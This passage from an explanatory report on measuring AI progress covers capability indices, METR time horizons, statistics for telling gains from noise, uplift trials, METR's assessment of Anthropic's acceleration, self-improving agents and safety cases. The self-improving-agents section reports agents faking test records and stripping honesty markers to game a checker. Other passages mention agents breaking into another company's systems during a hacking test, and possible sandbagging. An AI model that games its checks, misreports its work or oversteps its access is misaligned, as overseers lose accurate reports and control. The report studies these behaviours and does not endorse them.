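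*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that estimates uncertainty better and compares AI models directly. The Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of values, and the share of sets in which one AI model beats another estimates the probability that it is better. This is more informative than checking whether the two models' intervals overlap, because both scores may depend on the same uncertain test.

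Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index gains its breadth by giving up a real-world unit such as hours. Its zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80. Like any average, the index can also hide a loss in one ability. Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the resulting horizons are far too long for real research work.

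An index can still measure a change of pace, and METR used Anthropic's own index to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the real speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

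The ratio depends on the earlier period as much as on the later one, and METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index had normally risen by 1.3 points a month instead of 1, for example, a recent rise of 1.9 points a month would be a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. METR also notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle these questions themselves.

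OpenAI has proposed a third scale that uses no tasks at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no scaffold and no grading of answers.

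The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but points out that the result depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative natural logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 3,000 for each model. If one developer splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,200, the perplexities are e² ≈ 7.4 and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, though the result would still depend on the text.

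Zvi's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that perplexity measures only the main phase of training and misses what developers add afterwards. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. In that time, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Assessors who relied on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

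### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model usually fails, because otherwise the results contain very little information about where success drops to 50%.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours, there are ten of them, and b is 0.6. If an assessor estimated the horizon from those ten tasks alone, it would depend on the number solved as follows:

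| Long tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 66 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 161 hours |

One more success roughly doubles the horizon, and all three estimates lie well beyond the longest task in the test. METR uses all its tasks, which helps, but its interval for Opus 4.6 was similarly wide. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by someone at METR, suggested that METR's evaluation team might be unable to write new, similar software tasks hard enough to last through the year. Nguyen and Fithian date the last point on the old chart to May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos.

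METR published a new assessment on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present results for public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The rest of their title says these abilities "are getting harder to measure". They use time horizons and a measure called the MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, most clearly on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming.

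Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choices that may take months to prove right or wrong, such as which research direction to pursue.

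Judgement seems to be improving as well. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The staff found none of the designs useful, so a model can apparently reach this bar without producing anything METR would want to use. These ratings show the direction of change but not its speed, because nobody knows how far apart two ratings are.

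Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The researchers scoring the work may also become stricter or more lenient over time. Assessors could reduce this problem by keeping the old models' work and having the same people score it together with the new work, without knowing which model produced what.

Human times are again a problem for the longer tasks. Even in METR's January test, people had actually completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other 26 times were estimates. Paying several engineers for weeks of work on a single task is expensive, so estimates will probably become more common. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks need not follow the same pattern as shorter ones. There could be another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 200 hours, and a model that crossed it would seem to have improved enormously.

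### Telling a gain from noise

Even if nothing about the test has changed, a higher score may be luck. Suppose a system solves 60% of 500 tasks in March, and its successor solves 63% in September. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 500] ≈ 3.1 percentage points.

The 3-point gain is about one standard error. Its 95% interval is about −3 to +9, so the successor could easily be no better.

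If both systems attempted the same 500 tasks, their results are not independent, because both tend to succeed on the easy ones. With a correlation of r between the results, the standard error becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, about 2.2 points each. If r is 0.7, the result is about 1.7 points, and the same gain is now nearly two standard errors. The interval runs from about −0.3 to +6.3. This is the paired comparison used earlier for two versions of a system, written in terms of the correlation. It corresponds to the successor solving about 43 tasks that the old system failed, and failing about 28 that the old system solved.

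For a 3-point gain to reach the usual 5% significance level, the assessors would need about 2,000 tasks with independent results but only about 600 with paired results.

These calculations assume that each task provides separate evidence, which is often untrue. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the others. If the average family has m tasks and the correlation within it is q, then n tasks provide about as much information as

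n / (1 + (m − 1)q)

independent ones. With about 2.9 tasks per family and an assumed correlation of 0.5, METR's 228 tasks would be worth about 117.

Running each task several times removes some of the luck, but less than one might expect. Part of the variation in a score comes from which tasks the assessors happened to choose, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce it. If V is the variation in success rates between tasks, W is the average variation between runs of the same task, and each of n tasks gets k runs, then

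standard error = √[(V + W/k) / n].

Suppose that W makes up a fifth of the total in the example above, so that V is 0.192 and W is 0.048. Running each task five times would reduce the standard error of the 60% score only from 2.2 points to 2.0. Spending the same money on running 2,500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.0 point. In METR's data, the variation between runs was small. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either passed every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates METR's type of curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%.

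Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks. In the example, running each task five times would cut the standard error of the difference from 1.7 points to about 1.1. A gain of 3 points would then be about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the successor is better at tasks of this kind.

Repeating a test also guards against a result that someone picked because it looked good. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

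Gains that small can easily come from luck. If training time had a standard deviation of 0.5% across identical runs, the fastest of 100 runs would typically be about 1.25% faster than average without any improvement. An assessor can check whether a gain is real by rerunning the fastest version several times and judging it only by the new runs.

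## Checking measured improvements against outcomes

If a gain holds up when assessors rerun the test, they have still shown only that the system does better on that test. An outcome is an effect outside the test, such as a repair that still works a month later, a laboratory procedure that a novice completes, or a program that people install and use.

It is easy to confuse whether higher scores predict larger effects with whether a particular change caused a particular gain. The programming assistant's new scaffold may have raised its score on the security test even if attackers who use the assistant break into no more systems than before. Customers may also be finishing more repairs since the scaffold was introduced, but only because they have hired more people to review code.

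### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025 the best models matched or beat human experts on many written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together model a method for producing viruses from genetic material. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of the whole workflow, before the trial began.

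Only about four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points. The models may have made no difference, but the result is also consistent with the models nearly doubling novices' chances of completing it.

The separate tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better on four of the five. On the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

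The trial suggests that models with expert-level scores did not make novices competent at laboratory work in 2025. It can't show whether models with higher scores have larger effects, because that would take at least two trials with models of different ability. Someone would have to repeat the trial with a 2026 model, similar participants and the same tasks.

### Software developers with and without AI

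METR has come closer to such a repetition with software developers. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use it, although they had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

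METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they don't trust these figures, partly because more developers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up.

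Some developers joined but withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which can make the measured time saving too low. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and has no effect on the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks AI speeds up, only 20 of the remaining 70 benefit, and the trial measures a saving of 14%.

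Working with several AI agents at once also made time harder to measure. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks might record an hour for each task, although all three took one hour in total. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer tools probably speed developers up, and by more than the raw data suggest. Rising test scores would lead us to expect a change in this direction. However, the participants, the pay and the mix of tasks changed along with the tools, so the two trials can't show how much extra speed comes with a given rise in scores. METR is now looking at other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

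Finishing tasks sooner doesn't necessarily lead to more software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both percentages applied to the same developers, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity (2.8/1.3). The extra code might improve the releases in ways that downloads don't measure, but it might also be longer than necessary or still awaiting review. A company could therefore see a large increase in lines of code without gaining any users.

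### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe outcomes that outsiders can't, because their own staff use the models all day. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often AI succeeded at research tasks of different lengths inside the company. It extended the series in November, and Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period.

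In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. By his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an increase he made to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Converting scores on a general capability index into time horizons gives roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

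If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is only about 20 months of progress. Naam replies that the real horizon isn't following the same curve with a delay. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast, so the gap widened.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's figures reflect the speed of its own specialists, a ten-hour task by METR's measure might count as one hour in OpenAI's figures. Correcting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

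The slow growth is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to give the AI. As a model improves, they may hand it harder work of the same length. Here is an invented example for half-hour tasks:

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 95% | 50% | 20% | 86% |
| July | 98% | 65% | 50% | 81.5% |

The model got better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate fell. OpenAI could check for this by keeping a sample of January's requests and giving them to each new model.

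An 80% success rate may also be the wrong standard for work that someone can check quickly. A researcher who can tell in a minute whether an eight-hour job has worked will gladly delegate it at a 50% success rate. Naam's figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job a company can delegate without checking. They are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, which depends on what people do with the successes and how much the failures slow them down.

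### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure that speed-up directly at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use.

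METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

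METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's capability index described earlier. The 95% interval for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

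When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. It offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with its competitors.

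#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Interviewees said that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although they saw early signs that this might change.

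Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The 12-fold increase in productivity mentioned earlier comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the job as a whole goes

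1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

People are also poor judges of their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial showed. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR had already objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

The 80% estimate has met a more technical objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

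software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. If a fifth of the growth in labour came from hiring people, AI's direct share would be 44%. Tadepalli also puts that share below half once he counts the growth in research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for the main training runs.

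His argument still leaves room for a larger indirect effect. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI caused that part of the acceleration too. AI's estimated effect is therefore larger if we assume that Anthropic would not have bought the extra hardware without AI assistants than if we assume it would have bought the hardware anyway.

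The same equation can be used to check the staff's estimates. With research compute unchanged, a 12-fold increase in labour would make progress 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR measured. A roughly 3.2-fold increase would explain the measured 1.9.

None of these calculations can replace a comparison group. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but many things changed there at once. An experiment could randomly assign some research teams to an older model for a month, but the teams might refuse, as METR's developers did. The index is also a set of benchmarks. Its bias towards easily checked tasks may exaggerate progress, but METR also found signs that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real effects.

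#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and readers can't see why.

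Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is plausible for details of training methods but less convincing for summary figures, which would help outsiders judge the estimate without revealing how Anthropic achieved the gains.

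METR was in a stronger position than most outside assessors because it could disclose that the redactions mattered. It also criticised Anthropic in a separate review published the same day. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to be cautious.

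The public estimate is best read as a judgement by informed people with some independence, supported by one index that outsiders can partly check. It is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and weaker evidence about how much of the speedup AI caused. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the findings already put Anthropic past its own policy threshold for such acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

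### A log of changes and outcomes

A developer can make its own causes easier to trace by writing down what it expects from each change before testing it. The programming assistant's developer might keep a log like this one, with invented figures:

| Change | Expected effect | Measured effect | Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold reruns the program before submitting a repair | +4 points on the repair test, fewer repairs undone by customers | +5 points | Repairs undone within 30 days fell from 12% to 9% | Keep |
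| New wording of the instructions | +2 points on the repair test | +6 points, but 0 on new tasks | No change | Drop |
| Budget doubled | +3 points on the repair test | +3 points | Repairs undone unchanged, cost per repair up 80% | Use for difficult jobs only |
| Search of old error reports | +2 points on the repair test, none on the security test | +2 points, and +9 on the security test | Not released | Reassess security first |

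The developer has to write down the expected effect before measuring the change. After seeing a gain of 5 points, almost anyone can think of a reason why the change produced it. A prediction written beforehand can turn out to be wrong, and if many predictions in the log are wrong, the developer doesn't understand its system as well as it thought. In the last row, for example, the assistant probably learned something about security flaws from the error reports, a possibility nobody had considered.

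The outcome column keeps the developer from treating the test as the goal. Doubling the budget affected the test results exactly as the developer predicted, but it raised customers' bills without benefiting them. Some outcomes take months to appear, so the developer should also record when it will check for them. It should keep rejected changes in the log too, so that later readers can tell how many ideas the team tried.

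### The best of many variants

The number of ideas matters because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of the assistant's instructions that are in fact equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The best of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner will look about

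1.87 × 3 ≈ 5.6 points

better than it is. The error grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Variants tried | Average error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |

An ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the developer had chosen the variant before seeing the results. With a standard error of 3 points, the interval extends about 5.9 points either way, so the average winner's true score is barely inside it.

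Usually the variants do differ, and part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of τ around an average, and each measurement has a standard error of σ, then the best estimate of a variant's true score is

average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured score − average),

provided the true scores and the errors both follow normal distributions. With τ = 2 and σ = 3, the fraction is 4/13, or about 0.31. The best of 20 variants will then appear about 6.7 points above the average, but only about 2.1 of those points will be real. It is still sensible to choose the winner. The mistake is to report 6.7 points as its advantage.

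The simplest remedy, as in elicitation, is to measure the winning variant again on a test set that wasn't used to choose it. Such a retest exposed the new wording in the log. But if the developer repeatedly uses that set and keeps only the variants that do well on it, the set becomes part of the selection. A team that tests hundreds of changes a year therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, or has to save its best ones for rare occasions.

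Fresh tasks correct for luck, but they can't show whether the test measures anything that matters. For that, the developer can use a staged release, in which a random share of customers gets the new version first. Suppose one customer in ten gets the scaffold that reruns programs. Customers later undo 9% of 1,000 repairs made with it, compared with 12% of 9,000 repairs made without it. The standard error of the difference is

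√(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 9,000) ≈ 1.0 point,

so the drop of 3 points is about three standard errors. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because repairs for the same customer tend to succeed or fail together. Random assignment matters here. If the developer let customers volunteer, the most skilled ones might sign up first and get better results with any version.

Staged release also limits the damage from a common fault in the new version, but it does much less against rare and severe harm. If a new ability leads to a serious attack once in a million sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions will almost certainly show no such attack. The last change in the log therefore has to pass a new security assessment before even a few customers get it.

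### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some AI agents now carry out this cycle of change, test and selection on themselves. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was beneficial. Practical systems cannot produce such proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test score.

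Their agent writes software, and its own scaffold is software, so it can edit itself. The weights of the underlying model never change. The process begins with one simple agent in an archive, then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A model reads records of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement.
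3. The parent edits its own code to make the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of programming tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
5. The program adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps working agents even if they score worse than their parents, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. A version of the system that built only on the latest agent made less progress.

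After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to make several attempts and choose among them. The improvements also helped when the researchers replaced the underlying model with a different one, so the agents had not just adapted to the quirks of a single model.

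Luck can't explain most of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench. The most promising agents attempted 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for a score near 50%. If all 80 agents had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been too high by about 2.4 standard errors, or 8.4 points. A fresh set of tasks would still have given a better estimate of the final agent's ability.

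The score did not reveal a more serious problem. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests on their code and wrote fake records of the results. They then read these records and took them as evidence that the code worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop this by having the system improve a score for honest tool use, which depended on special markers in the records. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score, because the checking program could no longer detect the invented results. The researchers noticed because they had kept a readable history of every change.

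SWE-bench counts a repair as correct if the program passes a set of automated tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the program and causes no new problems. METR asked maintainers to review repairs that had passed, and reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. An agent that keeps whatever passes more tests has no incentive to improve on the other qualities maintainers judge.

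A successor, the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), addresses another weakness of the score. The researchers found that an agent's own test score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would perform, so their system chooses parents by their descendants' results. This produced better agents with less computing time.

The change makes the search more efficient, but the descendants' results still come from the same kind of programming test, so a fault the test can't detect can pass from one generation to the next. A developer using such a system could reduce this risk by keeping the checking program where the agents can't edit it, and by periodically giving the best agents to maintainers who don't know which version wrote each repair. The developer would also need to run tests that play no part in selection, including security tests, since an agent that gets better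 at repairing programs may also get better at breaking into them.

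## From test results to a judgement that the system is safe

In March, the coding agent in the earlier worked example solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and its company concluded that the agent didn't yet need stronger safeguards. The test alone couldn't establish this, so the company also had to make assumptions about attackers, the test, and how the agent would change before the next test.

Engineers in dangerous industries use a safety case to set out why they judge a system to be safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a test or document can support each one, so a critic can point to the exact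 step that fails.

### The argument from inability

The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it couldn't cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case by listing abilities the system must not have and giving evidence that it lacks each one. The paper offers this only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans and colleagues, develops the idea for hacking. It starts with accounts of how an attack could happen, derives test tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests and connects the results to the main claim.

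An argument of this kind needs five premises:

1. The threats the developer considered are the ones that matter.
2. The test tasks are no harder than the real steps to harm.
3. Elicitation came close to the most the system can do.
4. The result lies below the threshold by more than the error.
5. The system in use is the one assessed, and it will stay within the margin until the next assessment.

A list of threats can only contain what somebody thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test. A safety case about malicious customers would not have covered this, because no customer was involved. A defender of the argument can reply that a weak system can't carry out unlisted threats either. For example, a model that loses track after five minutes can't complete a plan that takes a week. This was a good reply for the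 models of 2023, but it gets weaker as systems learn to work for days. The developer then has to limit its claim to the threats it has examined.

The second premise allows the developer to infer failure in the world from failure on a test. If the real steps are at least as hard as the tasks, then

P(success in reality) ≤ P(success on the test).

But a test can be harder than a real attack. Its designers may use a fully updated server, while an attacker looks for a hospital that hasn't installed updates for a year. They may also require the system to work alone, although a human attacker could take over for the one step it can't manage. Goemans and colleagues' method helps a reader spot these differences by comparing each task with the part of the attack it represents. Assessors can also add deliberately easy versions of the tasks. If the system fails even with an outdated server and a person's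 help, the premise is much better supported.

Nobody can prove that a better prompt, scaffold or round of training doesn't exist, so critics can always challenge the third premise. The developer can answer that elicitation only has to match what attackers could plausibly do before the next assessment, and that a second team has tried to beat the score and failed. This answer doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose. Anthropic's February 2026 safety case on sabotage by its models therefore separately claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine the company's assessment of the model's goals. This inability argument also becomes harder to make as models improve.

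The fourth and fifth premises share the same margin. The developer needs

upper end of the score's interval + gains that elicitation missed + growth before the next assessment < threshold.

For the coding agent in March, the upper end was 20% and the threshold was 40%, which left 20 points for the other two terms. By June, a browser and a larger budget had raised the score by 19 points, leaving one point for everything elicitation had missed.

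The threshold may be a guess too. A company that sets its threshold for stronger safeguards at 40% can rarely show that attacks start to work at 40% rather than 25%. The best defence of a rough threshold is that it still makes it harder for the company to explain away a bad result, provided the company sets it before the test and errs on the low side.

The objection to the fifth premise is that someone may change the system the day after the assessment. The usual remedy is to give the conclusion an expiry date and a list of triggers for reviewing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed that developers of frontier AI also update their safety cases over time. The structure of a safety case makes this easier. When the coding agent gets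 a browser, for example, its company can find every claim that depends on a test run without a browser.

If each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer needs to be about 99% confident in each premise. If any premise is false, the developer can no longer claim to have shown that the system is safe, although it may still be.

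Developers can save work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 stated that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had judged very low. With this method, any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low", which made the starting point of the comparison less certain.

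### What no successes prove

The most reassuring result an assessor can get is that the system never succeeded. If a system fails n independent tries, the 95% upper limit p on its success rate is the rate at which so many failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 failures, p is 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries is almost certain to succeed at least once. More generally, an attacker with k tries could have a chance of success as high as

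1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Failed tries in the test | Upper limit on the success rate | Attacker's chance in 100 tries, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the last figure at 5%, assessors need about 58 failed tries for every try the attacker gets. That is practical for a short task, but hardly anyone can run a simulated attack on a company network 5,840 times.

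The true rate may be far below the limit, and most people would think so after 50 failures. Part of their confidence comes from what they believed before the test. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system can't do the task at all, and otherwise considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 50 failures, the assessor should be about 98% sure that the system can't do it. A more suspicious assessor who starts at 5%, and reasons just as correctly from the same test, should end at about 73%.

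Assessors can learn more from each run by recording how far the system got. Two systems might each fail all 50 attempts at a 32-step task. One that always fails at the second step is probably a long way from success, but one that often reaches the 31st may need only a slightly better scaffold.

### A survey in place of saturated tests

Arguing that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities gets harder when the system passes the tests meant to show its limits. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Anthropic reported that the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level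 researcher. That limit was based on the judgement of the person who designed the tests.

That score removed a reason for thinking that Opus 4.6 wasn't as good as a researcher, but didn't show that the model was. In November 2025, in a thread reposted by the forum user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk had already objected that all of Anthropic's research tests for the previous model were close to saturation. He thought they provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration, though he also suspected that staff overestimated how much the model helped them.

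The main remaining evidence in February was a survey of 16 technical staff on whether scaffolding and better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of them believed the model met the threshold. They pointed out that it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

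METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the questionnaire, on which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic's report could have described them in the same words. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four ended up below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but METR found that Anthropic's report had counted this person as a no.

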